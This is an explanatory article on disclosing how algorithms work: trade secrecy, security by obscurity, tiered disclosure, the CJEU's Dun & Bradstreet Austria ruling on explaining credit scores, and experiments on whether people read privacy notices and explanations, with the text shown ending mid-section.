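# Disclosing how algorithms work and where code fails: public descriptions, outside researchers' reports, and code sharing for AI safety

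## Three kinds of disclosure and what limits them

Disclosure, in software and artificial intelligence (AI), means giving people outside an organisation information about how its systems work or where they fail. Some organisations disclose because a law or a court compels them, and others because they expect outsiders to find mistakes that their own staff missed. Three forms are directly relevant to safety: plain-language descriptions of algorithms, reports of defects by outside researchers, and the sharing of code or safety information with a government or another company.

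An algorithm description explains in ordinary language what a system does, which inputs it uses and how they affect its output. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford study of proposals for regulating AI, mention the public algorithm registers that Amsterdam and Helsinki launched in 2020. A resident who learns from a register that software sorts benefit applications can ask what data the software uses or contest its result.

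In a defect report, an outside researcher tells the people who maintain a piece of software, and can repair it, about a problem they did not know it had. Researchers who look for defects in good faith so that the owner can fix them are called white-hat researchers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs a platform for such reports, which by August 2023 had helped federal agencies find more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, meaning defects that an attacker could exploit. In AI, "flaw" is a broader term than "vulnerability" and covers any behaviour or condition of a system that breaches a safety, security or other policy.

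In code sharing, a company shows a few outsiders how its product works and keeps that information from everyone else. The recipient may be a regulator, an expert working for a court or a litigant, or another company that wants to know whether its own product has the same weakness. In 2021, for instance, a federal court in New York required disclosure of how COMPAS, a program that scores offenders' risk of reoffending, computes its scores. The information went to the plaintiff's expert, who could then look for errors in the method.

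### What there is to disclose

Programmers write source code, human-readable instructions that a computer turns into a running program. In ordinary software, the code contains the rules the program follows, so if a payroll program underpays someone, a competent reader can in principle find the line responsible.

The source code of a machine-learning system mostly sets out a structure and a procedure for training it on examples, called the training data. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine most of what the model does. Someone who reads only the code therefore finds out very little about what the model learned. The weights are also hard to interpret, because there are perhaps billions of them and no single line in the file corresponds to a rule. Guha and colleagues describe the techniques for explaining such models as technically unsettled, with no agreed measure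 of success.

The legal scholar Charlotte Tschider argues in *Beyond the "Black Box"* (2021) that even the creators of a neural network do not fully understand it, and that any explanation of an algorithm that keeps learning would soon be out of date. The second point applies only to systems that keep learning in use, and many models keep the same weights from one release to the next. Tschider also argues that the choice of data, the training process and the design of the surrounding system do more than the algorithm to determine whether the result is safe and fair. This point applies more widely, and it means that a law requiring an explanation of the algorithm may require the wrong thing.

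Knowing what data a model was trained on is also not enough to tell how reliable it is. Meta trained a language model called Galactica on a curated collection of scientific publications, and it still produced false scientific statements, much as models trained on unfiltered web text did. Guha and colleagues use this example to argue for disclosing test results, which show how often a system errs and for whom. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic tools needs their error rates more than a list of their data sources. But test results come from whoever ran the test, and an auditor needs the code and the data to reproduce them.

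### Competitors, attackers and people who game the system

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Trade secret law forbids taking the information by improper means, such as breach of confidence, but competitors may invent the same thing independently or take a product apart to learn how it works. A company that posts its algorithm on a public website loses this protection because the algorithm is no longer secret, but a company that shows it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement keeps its rights.

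Information that a company files with a government can still reach its competitors. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, but companies and financial analysts have used requests under the Act so heavily to learn about other firms that Guha and colleagues write of legalised corporate espionage.

In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that the usual defence of trade secrecy often fails for algorithms that make decisions about people. That defence is that secrecy lets innovators recover what they spent before others copy them. But if a public body has paid a developer to build a system, the contract has already covered the cost. The law's normal limits on secrecy also have little effect on these algorithms. A competitor can buy a machine and take it apart, but a scoring algorithm stays inside one company and its results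 go out one by one to people who rarely compare them, so the secret can last longer than a reasonable reward for the investment would require.

A competitor who obtains the code costs the company money, but an attacker who obtains it may hurt the company's customers, so security is a separate reason for secrecy. A confidentiality agreement largely addresses the commercial concern, because the owner can sue a recipient who breaks it. It does much less to stop attackers, because each additional copy gives them another place to steal the code from.

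Organisations also fear that people will game a system once they know its rules. New York City's school officials cite both gaming and trade secrecy as reasons not to tell parents how the admissions lottery works. Cofone and Strandburg think the danger is real only when four conditions all hold: the algorithm measures its target imperfectly, the disclosure concerns something people can change, the change is worth the effort and expense, and it raises the score without making the person more deserving. For example, people can't change their age, so they can't game a rule based on it. A borrower who pays off debts to raise a credit score has become a better risk, which is what the lender wanted.

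### The case against relying on secrecy

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause its owner no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "The enemy knows the system being used." In a modern cipher only the key has to stay secret, and the owner can replace a leaked key quickly, whereas replacing a design takes far longer. Security specialists criticize reliance on a hidden design as "security by obscurity".

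Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain how the field came to this view and ask what AI developers could take from it. They concede that hiding a design helps, because attackers must first work out how it functions, but they object to relying on secrecy. A defect exists whether or not outsiders know about it, and an attacker may find it while the owner feels safe. Secrecy also keeps away people who would have reported the defect and prevents other designers from learning to avoid it.

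In their longest example, companies and public bodies published "anonymised" records, including Netflix viewing histories, believing that nobody could tell whose they were. Researchers then identified people in several such datasets. Earlier warnings had changed little, but these working attacks made organisations more cautious and spurred better mathematics for measuring how much a dataset reveals about one person. The example also shows a risk of openness, because releasing the data had done the damage and no one could take the records back.

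The usual practice in computer security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a defect privately to those who can fix it and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. The time between the report and publication is called the disclosure window. The security writer Bruce Schneier has pointed out that open code improves safety only if people actually study it and its developers fix the problems those people find.

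How far all this carries over to AI is uncertain, and Hall and colleagues are frank about where the analogy strains:

- In conventional security a system's design is separate from the private data that passes through it, so one can publish the design and expose nobody. A trained model carries traces of its training data. Releasing its weights, or even letting outsiders query it, can leak some of that data.
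- The finder of a software defect usually knows whom to tell. If a model has memorised somebody's personal records, the finder could tell the developer, the owner of the dataset or the people in the records, and their interests may conflict.
- Developers train and judge models by numerical measures. Once a measure is public, people may start to aim at the measure itself, and it stops measuring what it did. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research, where publishing a design does not as a rule make it worse at its job.

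The analogy is weaker still for misuse. Kerckhoffs's principle is about systems that must withstand an enemy. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack has not broken the model, which is working as built. Hall and colleagues compare this with the old dispute over encrypted messaging, which criminals also use. They favour open research there because the same tool protects dissidents and journalists, though they accept that the answer depends on the balance of harm and benefit in each case. It also matters whether a repair is possible. The owner of a program can send out a patch, but a developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. So the security tradition strongly supports reporting flaws and outside scrutiny of designs, and gives much weaker support to publishing weights.

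### Limited attention

A disclosure can be accurate and harmless and still have no effect because nobody reads it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that laws requiring businesses and professionals to inform the people they deal with chronically fail. They do not deny that information can help, but they object to standard notices, prepared in advance, that contain what a lawmaker thinks people need. A single document can contain too much information, and people also receive too many documents. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, illustrates the second problem with mortgages. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau carefully redesigned a loan form, and the new form did well in its tests, but borrowers at a closing receive at least 50 forms, often totaling more than a hundred pages. Every new mandate competes for the same limited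 attention, and no single agency has the power to reduce the total number of forms.

They also list harms caused by disclosure rules. Compliance costs are largely fixed, which favours big firms over small ones. Educated readers gain the most from disclosure, though everyone pays for it. A notice that meets the formal requirements can also protect an oppressive contract term, because a court that might have struck out the term as hidden finds that the customer was told about it.

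Craswell (2013) agrees with most of the economic side of this argument, but objects in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* that Ben-Shahar and Schneider never say what would count as success. Some disclosures aim to help buyers choose among existing products. Others may lead sellers to improve a product to avoid publishing a bad figure about it, an effect Craswell discusses for restaurant hygiene grades and fuel-economy ratings. This second kind of disclosure could succeed even if few customers read it closely, and a test of what customers remember would miss the effect.

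The other main reply is that someone else can read the disclosures for the public. Securities analysts turn company filings into share prices that ordinary investors can follow, and doctors explain the risks of a treatment to their patients. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* likewise suggests that mandatory disclosure may work better in securities regulation. Journalists, researchers and regulators could interpret disclosures about software in the same way. Hall and colleagues make the related point that people cross bridges without understanding them because they can rely on certification and inspection.

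Ben-Shahar writes that intermediaries are mostly a substitute for compulsory disclosure and do not need it for their work. That is plausible for a product that a reviewer can buy and test, but much less so for an algorithm inside a bank or a government office, where often only the operator can tell how good the decisions are. An intermediary needs access to such an algorithm, and probably a law to get it. Access still does not guarantee that the information is true. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, left its facial-recognition system out of a public inventory of government AI because it declined to class the system as AI. Guha and colleagues therefore look for disclosures that the recipient can understand, act on, and verify, either directly or through a third party.

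### Different information for different recipients

If publication helps competitors and attackers while experts do most of the useful reading, the obvious compromise is tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different information. Cofone and Strandburg make the fullest argument for it, using the principal-agent problem from economics. In this problem, one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has interests of its own, and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the organisation that uses a decision-making algorithm as its agent. The public cannot tell whether the organisation has an honest reason for secrecy or is hiding poor work, so a claim that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or let people game the algorithm should always lead to further inquiry.

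Under their scheme, the organisation first publishes an error profile showing how often the algorithm wrongly returns a yes and how often it wrongly returns a no, overall and for each significant group. For a lender, these errors are loans to people who defaulted and refusals of people who would have repaid. Publishing these figures does not help applicants manipulate the algorithm or competitors copy it. If the errors look lopsided, for example because wrongful refusals fall mostly on one group, the organisation must justify them. If it cannot, it must disclose more. The most sensitive material can go to a narrower audience, so an independent auditor, an expert agency or a judge might see code that the public does not.

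Several kinds of disclosure reveal more than error rates but less than the full code, including descriptions of the method, the sources of the training data, and code with the sensitive parts removed. Cofone and Strandburg see value in plain descriptions but recognise their limits. A hiring company may truthfully state that its algorithm takes fairness into account without revealing that the training data favoured one group.

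The scheme has weak points, some of which its proponents acknowledge. Organisations often have to calculate error rates from incomplete data. A lender does not find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so half of its error profile is an estimate. An auditor may go easy on the company that pays its fee, and an agency may lack people who understand both lending and machine learning. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret algorithm that people could game is sometimes the best available, because a more accurate one would cost too much. They also designed the scheme for systems that make decisions about individual people. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions of every kind and has no single error rate to publish, so someone must first decide which tests matter.

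Even so, tiered disclosure offers options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so calling a system simply "open" or "closed" is too crude. Source code that would help rivals if it were posted on a public website can instead be shown to a regulator for inspection. Depending on the case, a disclosure may also take up staff time, reveal a secret, help an attacker or waste its readers' attention. Judging a particular case requires knowing what the organisation or researcher disclosed, to whom, what changed as a result, and what burden or harm it caused.

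## Explaining a credit score: the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how the company had arrived at her score, it told her little and claimed a trade secret. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that she had a right to an explanation she could understand, and that the company could not decide by itself what to keep secret.

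The customer, called CK in the court papers, relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 prohibits decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. To make those rights usable, Article 15(1)(h) lets the person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data.

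### From a phone contract to the EU's highest court

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that a protected trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more. It had told her only that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not work out from this how the company had produced her score. It concluded that Dun & Bradstreet had therefore broken the GDPR by failing to explain the score, or at least by failing to justify not explaining it.

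The decision was final, yet CK got nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing it, declared that the company had done its duty, although the company had supplied no new information since the ruling. CK then sued the council in Vienna's Administrative Court, and that court asked an expert what the company owed her. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
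- the mathematical formula
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data earn the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed her credit standing as very good, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

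In February 2022 the Vienna court referred questions to the CJEU about how detailed the explanation must be, whether the recipient must be able to verify it, and what should happen if it contains trade secrets or other people's data. It also asked about an Austrian law that as a rule denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret.

The CJEU put these questions on hold while it decided a similar dispute from Germany. A lender there had turned down a woman after a negative report from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The German court had found that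 a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If SCHUFA had been right, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the bank would generally not have known enough to give one.

### What the company has to explain

In CK's case, the CJEU started from the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which differs between the EU's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require useful information, and the Spanish and Polish versions require significant information. The English word "meaningful" can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the court based its test on those two words.

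The judges then turned to Article 12 of the GDPR, which requires information for individuals to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Finally, they considered the purpose of the right and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation, because people who do not know the reasons for a decision cannot contest it effectively. Earlier readers of the GDPR could doubt this, because the word "explanation" appears only in the introductory recitals, not in the article itself.

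The controller must therefore explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the particular result. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and an account of a method it did not use on her would not count. This matters in her case because there appeared to be two results: a good one, which the company said came from weighting her data equally, and the bad one behind the refusal. The CJEU said that she could demand the profile sent to the phone operator. If the Vienna court confirmed that the two results differed, the company would also have to explain how it had reached the bad one.

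A complex formula on its own fails the test, and so does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Most people could not tell from a formula why they had failed a credit check, and a description of every step would bury the few facts that mattered. The judges cited guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, under which controllers should find simple ways to state their reasons or criteria but need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. The judges did not forbid a company to provide its formula along with an explanation, but they ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining its decision.

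For scores like CK's, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. It left the court free to accept other kinds of explanation. A simple example of this kind, called a counterfactual explanation, is "You would have got the loan if your income had been €200 a month higher." The company produces it by changing one input and running the system again, so the method works even for a machine-learning model whose weights nobody can interpret.

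### One refusal explained three ways

An invented example shows how much the form of the answer matters. Suppose a credit agency scores applicants for phone contracts on four factors, each worth up to 100 points. The agency multiplies each factor's points by a weight and adds the results, and the phone operator accepts anyone whose total is at least 60. Having no unpaid bills earns 100 points, and having one earns 50. Each full year at the same address earns 10 points. Anna, who is 29, applies and gets a total of 48.

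| Factor | Anna's data | Points | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | One unpaid bill | 50 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Time at address | Two years | 20 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Age | 29 | 70 | 0.20 | 14 |
| Neighbourhood's repayment record | Good | 80 | 0.10 | 8 |
| **Total** | | | | **48** |

If Anna asks for an explanation, the agency could send her the formula:

> S = 0.40P + 0.30R + 0.20A + 0.10N. Accept if S ≥ 60.

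This is exact but almost useless to her, because she does not know what the letters stand for, how the agency turns her data into points, or that the agency has an unpaid bill on file. It would be much more valuable to a competitor, since the weights may come from years of repayment data. If the agency added the tables that convert data into points, as the Vienna expert wanted, a competitor could copy the whole model, and an applicant could calculate the easiest way to raise the score.

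Alternatively, the agency could send a vague notice:

> We assessed your application automatically, using your payment behaviour and socio-demographic data with appropriate weighting. Unfortunately, your result did not meet the required standard.

This explanation may be entirely true, and a competitor or someone who wants to game the score would learn nothing from it. But Anna cannot find anything in it to dispute. CK received something similar.

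An explanation that would probably meet the CJEU's test might read:

> We calculated your score automatically from your payment record, your time at your current address, your age and the repayment record of your neighbourhood. You scored 48 and needed 60. The main reason was an unpaid phone bill from March last year. Without it you would have scored 68, and the operator would have accepted you. You have lived at your address for two years. With six years you would have scored 60 and passed. A different age or neighbourhood, or both, would not have been enough. If any of this is wrong, or you disagree with the result, you can ask a member of staff to review it.

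If the bill belonged to the previous tenant of her flat, Anna can now prove it and ask for a new score.

Competitors can learn the four factors and the pass mark from this letter, and can work out that one unpaid bill took 20 points off Anna's score and that four more years at her address would have added 12. With enough such letters, they could reconstruct a formula this simple. The agency can make that harder by leaving out the totals and saying only which changes would have led to acceptance, and Anna would lose little. A model with hundreds of inputs would also be far harder to reconstruct.

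Under the conditions that Cofone and Strandburg set out, the agency can mention Anna's age and payment record without risking gaming. Time at address is easier to game, since someone could keep an old address registered after moving out. An agency worried about this can check addresses against other records or give the factor less weight.

A drawback of counterfactuals is that the company chooses which ones to mention. The agency could truthfully tell Anna that six years at her address would have been enough and say nothing about the bill. She would then miss the one item she could prove wrong. A counterfactual is therefore much safer alongside a list of the data used, and the CJEU's requirement that people can understand which of their data went into the decision supports including that list. Even a good letter doesn't show whether it is fair to judge Anna by her neighbours, or how often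 the system rejects people who would have paid. Answering those questions requires error rates for all applicants.

### Who decides what is secret

Under the GDPR's recitals, access to personal data should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets and the copyright in software, but these concerns should not lead to a refusal of all information. The CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person requesting access may see all or only part of it.

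If the agency objected to revealing its weights in Anna's case, it would show them to the authority instead. The authority could recalculate her 48 points, confirm that the letter was accurate, and decide that she could contest the refusal without the exact figures. If the dispute were about the weight on neighbourhood, the authority might decide that she needed that figure. This is the tiered disclosure described in the previous section, except that it starts from one person's request. The EU AI Act has separate rules on regulators' access to source code.

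Austrian law generally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The CJEU held that a member state may not do this, because EU law requires the competing interests to be weighed in each case. The company can still keep information confidential, but only if it persuades someone independent that the secret exists and that the harm from disclosure outweighs the customer's need.

The Vienna court had asked what rights the customer keeps if the authority sees more than she does, and had suggested a minimum list of disclosures that included the inputs, their influence on the score and the reasons for the score. The CJEU left the question largely open and gave no such list, so an applicant may have to argue for disclosure of a document she has not read.

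### Objections from companies and privacy advocates

Both Dun & Bradstreet and SCHUFA resisted giving details because of trade secrecy. The ruling still protects much of that secrecy. A customer who receives a proper explanation has no automatic right to the formula, and the company can submit sensitive material to an authority whose staff are bound by professional secrecy even after they leave. Companies with simple scores still gradually reveal their methods as they send explanations to many customers, though those scores are also the easiest for a rival to develop independently.

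A better objection is that, because authorities must weigh each case separately, a company cannot be sure beforehand what it may withhold and a customer may wait years for an answer. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. A general exclusion like Austria's would be quicker and more predictable, but it would deny people an explanation even when a few sentences would reveal almost nothing of commercial value. Standard explanation formats, approved by the authorities, would be a better way to save time.

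Companies that use machine learning can also say, as Tschider does of neural networks generally, that even the developers do not fully understand the system. Counterfactuals address much of this objection, because the company only has to observe how the output changes when the inputs change. They are less straightforward than in Anna's example, because in a complex model the effect of an unpaid bill may depend on income, age and many other things. A letter can therefore describe what would happen to one applicant but not state a general rule.

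The main privacy worry is that customers must take the explanation on trust. The Vienna court argued that the right would be useless if a company could supply false information and the recipient could not notice. This was a practical concern, because CK had two contradictory profiles. The CJEU addressed only part of it. It confirmed that people can see the personal data used about them and check that it is correct, which would reveal a debt wrongly attributed to them. But the judges did not require the list of comparable scores that the expert had proposed, and Anna could not tell from her letter whether the agency really used a weight of 0.40. An authority could find out, because the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs from a controller. It is unlikely to do so unless somebody complains, so most explanations will go unchecked.

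The right may also be easy to avoid. A company could ask an employee to approve every score and then argue that a human made the decision. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency cannot avoid the right by arguing that the bank made the decision if the bank follows its scores almost automatically. It is less clear how much independent judgment the employee must exercise when one company does both the scoring and the deciding. The right also helps only people who ask for an explanation and can follow it, and researchers have run experiments to test whether people can follow such explanations.

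### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate from June 2026, the Commission wanted to simplify the rules without weakening protection. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the Commission's text would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. Companies could have used the exceptions even where a human could have made the decision. If companies could justify fully automated refusals more easily, customers like CK would depend more on the explanation to challenge them.

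*Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights at work.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have retreated early from changing Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. That text is not conclusive, since the Council's presidency presented five compromise texts between January and June, and the June version still amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was backing away from simplification.

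The same package would also strengthen trade secrecy under the Data Act, which requires companies that hold certain data to share it with users and with third parties the users choose. Under the Council of the EU's June draft, a company could refuse to disclose trade secrets if it demonstrated a high risk that they would end up with firms in countries with weaker legal protection. Here too, the company would have to justify its refusal rather than just assert that the information was secret.

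The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament expected to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. Until they agree on a new text, Articles 15 and 22 remain in force as the CJEU interpreted them.

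## Experiments on whether people read and use disclosures

Anna can use the agency's letter only if she reads it, understands it and has some way to act on it. A disclosure can fail at any of these points, and the remedies differ. Better wording doesn't help someone who never opens the document, and someone who understands a contract may still have to accept it. Researchers have studied these failures with a fake social network, insurance policies, essay grades and apartment prices. Most participants took part online and lost little or nothing if they made a mistake.

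### Skipping the terms

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 undergraduates to sign up for an invented social network called NameDrop. The students could open the privacy policy or accept it unread, and 74% accepted it unread. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that would have taken about half an hour to read. All the students then had to go through the terms of service, a 16-minute read, and spent an average of 51 seconds there. The terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Some 93% agreed to them, and by the researchers' count 98% missed the clauses about the child and about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency. ScienceBlog reports that only nine students mentioned the child.

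Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, this time using terms that required users to give up a kidney. Nearly 78% accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and 83% accepted the terms. When the researchers asked for any concerns, four people mentioned the kidney. They infer that the other 496 probably never noticed the clause. That may be too strong, since some of the 83 people who rejected the terms could have seen it without writing it down.

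A more serious objection is that participants thought they were reviewing a site before its launch and knew they could delete the account afterwards, so they had little reason to read the terms. But people also skip terms outside experiments. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen that tracked more than 48,000 users of software companies' websites and found that under 0.2% visited the terms.

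In another part of the same survey, the older adults reported spending more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they joined. But the minority who opened NameDrop's policy spent 70 seconds on average, and half of them spent 24 seconds or less. What people say about their reading, or about the notices they would like, is therefore weak evidence of what they will do.

In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) argued that shorter and clearer policies would not be enough, because people go online to do something else and see any notice as an obstacle. Obar suggested learning from the tax system, where millions of Canadians manage difficult paperwork each year because they can get help with it.

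### Simpler notices

Lawmakers have mostly tried to improve the notices. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested whether this works, using an online survey about risky sexual behaviour that was presented as supporting research on sexually transmitted diseases. Respondents saw one of six versions of a privacy notice, and a control group saw a blank screen. All six versions had the same alarming content, including that the researchers would sell the answers and give them to insurance companies. The versions differed in how closely they followed recommended practice, such as using clear titles, concrete examples and active language.

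The better versions did not change what respondents understood about their rights or how much they revealed. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* reports that respondents were very pleased with the policy, and that those who had seen a blank screen were satisfied too. Ben-Shahar had already written a book against mandated disclosure, so the two researchers circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data, to show that they had not fitted the study to the answer they expected.

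The experiment measured behaviour, since people actually disclosed intimate facts. But it does not show whether respondents ignored the notice, read it without taking it in, or trusted a medical survey whatever its notice said.

Strahilevitz and Kugler gave 1,441 American users of email and social media short excerpts from real privacy policies about Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated scanning of email. Some read wording so vague that courts had found it inadequate, and others read an explicit version. There was evidence that participants read closely, but the two groups were equally likely to think they had agreed to the practice. They seem to have relied on what they already assumed companies were allowed to do.

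In *Read but Not Understood?*, Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026) found that reading an insurance policy excerpt can make people less accurate about what the policy covers. They asked about 2,500 US homeowners whether a typical home insurance policy would cover various losses, such as an electrical fire or a collapsed deck. One group answered from general knowledge, while the other first received the relevant excerpt from the most common American policy. Across seven clear-cut cases, the excerpt raised the share of correct answers by 13 to 34 percentage points in three, lowered it by 18 to 33 points in another three, and made no significant difference in one. People who had seen the excerpt were also more confident in their answers.

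The likely explanation is that these clauses often grant broad cover in their first lines and take some of it away further down, so a reader who stops early gets the wrong answer. Schwarcz and colleagues call this explanation speculative because their data cannot show whether people stopped reading or read on without understanding. They found no sign that richer or more financially experienced homeowners did better. They tested the insurers' own wording, so the experiment shows how badly standard text can mislead but not how much a plain rewrite would help.

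In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tested plain-language help with privacy policies. They asked 293 parents of young children to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app and to decide whether to allow it. Every parent received the full privacy policy in one of six designs, then took a six-question quiz and needed five correct answers to pass. In three of the designs, parents who failed had to review the material and try again, and they could not consent unless they passed.

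| Design | Passed at first attempt | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Highlighted, in timed sections | 30.6% | 24.5% |
| Highlighted, with plain-language notes (retake) | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Highlighted, in timed sections, with plain-language notes (retake) | 14.5% | 43.6% |
| Plain text, then timed illustrated slides (retake) | 41.7% | 31.2% |

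Plain-language notes beside the text helped very little on the first attempt at the quiz. The slides did best, but parents who saw them had encountered the key terms twice. After correcting for multiple comparisons, no design did reliably better than plain text. A second attempt helped more, and 66.4% of parents who retook the quiz improved, but only 67 of the 151 parents in the retake designs ever passed. Across all six designs, 85.4% of parents said they understood the terms.

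In the designs that let anyone consent, 97.3% of the parents who failed the quiz agreed to the policy, as did 96.9% of those who passed. Almost nobody who understood the policy refused it, so the experiment cannot show whether better understanding would protect people from bad terms. The parents' decision was also hypothetical, and 914 of the 1,207 people who started the study dropped out, mostly near the beginning. Those who stayed may have been more patient than ordinary users.

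Some redesigns have done better. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), which ran six online experiments for the British government, recommends presenting key terms as frequently asked questions, adding icons and giving information in short chunks when people need it. It says the evidence for using simpler language is mixed. Pearman, Young and Cranor (2022), in *User-friendly yet rarely read*, simplified the consent screens for a US health insurer's chatbot. People who read the new text better understood how the company might use their data, but most users still missed important information.

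### How much to explain about a grade

The experiments so far concern contracts and privacy notices, which people see before anything has gone wrong. People often get an explanation of an algorithm after they get its result, when they may be disappointed and more willing to read. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 students in a free online course who had written an essay for other students to grade. An algorithm adjusted those grades to correct for harsh, lenient or careless graders. The grades counted towards a course certificate.

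Kizilcec randomly gave each student one of three explanations. The first stated only the final grade. The second also briefly explained how the algorithm corrected for bias, and the third added the original grades and the adjustments. Students then rated how fair and accurate the grading was, how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly, and how well they understood the process. Kizilcec averaged the ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6 and counted students as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

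| Explanation | Disappointed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed students, trust was highest with the middle explanation and lowest with the fullest one. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused people or drew their attention back to the unwelcome result.

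The finding is often useful as a warning against overloading people, but it rests on six small groups, some of which probably had fewer than 20 students. The gap between disappointed and satisfied students closed in the middle row partly because satisfied students trusted the system less there than with no explanation. Trust is also a doubtful goal in itself. The middle explanation told students that the procedure corrected for unfair graders, and the same sentence might have raised trust in an algorithm that made no such correction. An explanation that only calmed rejected applicants would suit a credit agency, but it wouldn't give Anna what she needs to find the wrong bill.

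Recent research on explanations for recommendations still relies on what users say. In *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), social media users wanted short, non-technical explanations of why they saw particular posts, along with some control over them, but most had never encountered such an explanation. *From latent factors to language* (2025) describes a more careful design for film recommendations. Each of its four groups saw one kind of explanation or none, because asking people to compare several implies that one must be better. It still measured understanding by whether people agreed with statements such as "The explanation helps me understand why this movie was recommended to me." Most of the parents in the privacy experiment would have agreed with a similar statement even though most of them failed the quiz.

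### Catching a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by measuring what people did. In four experiments, they asked 3,800 participants to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from a statistical model. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. One version used two features, floor area and the number of bathrooms, and another used eight.

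In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part. Some saw a transparent model, with its multipliers on the screen and a description in simple English. Others saw an opaque one that gave only its prediction, and a comparison group had no model at all. For each apartment, participants with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers could therefore calculate two quantities:

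- **Simulation error**, the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess at it. A small gap means the participant understands how the model behaves. If someone guesses $900,000 and the model predicts $1.1 million, the error is $200,000.
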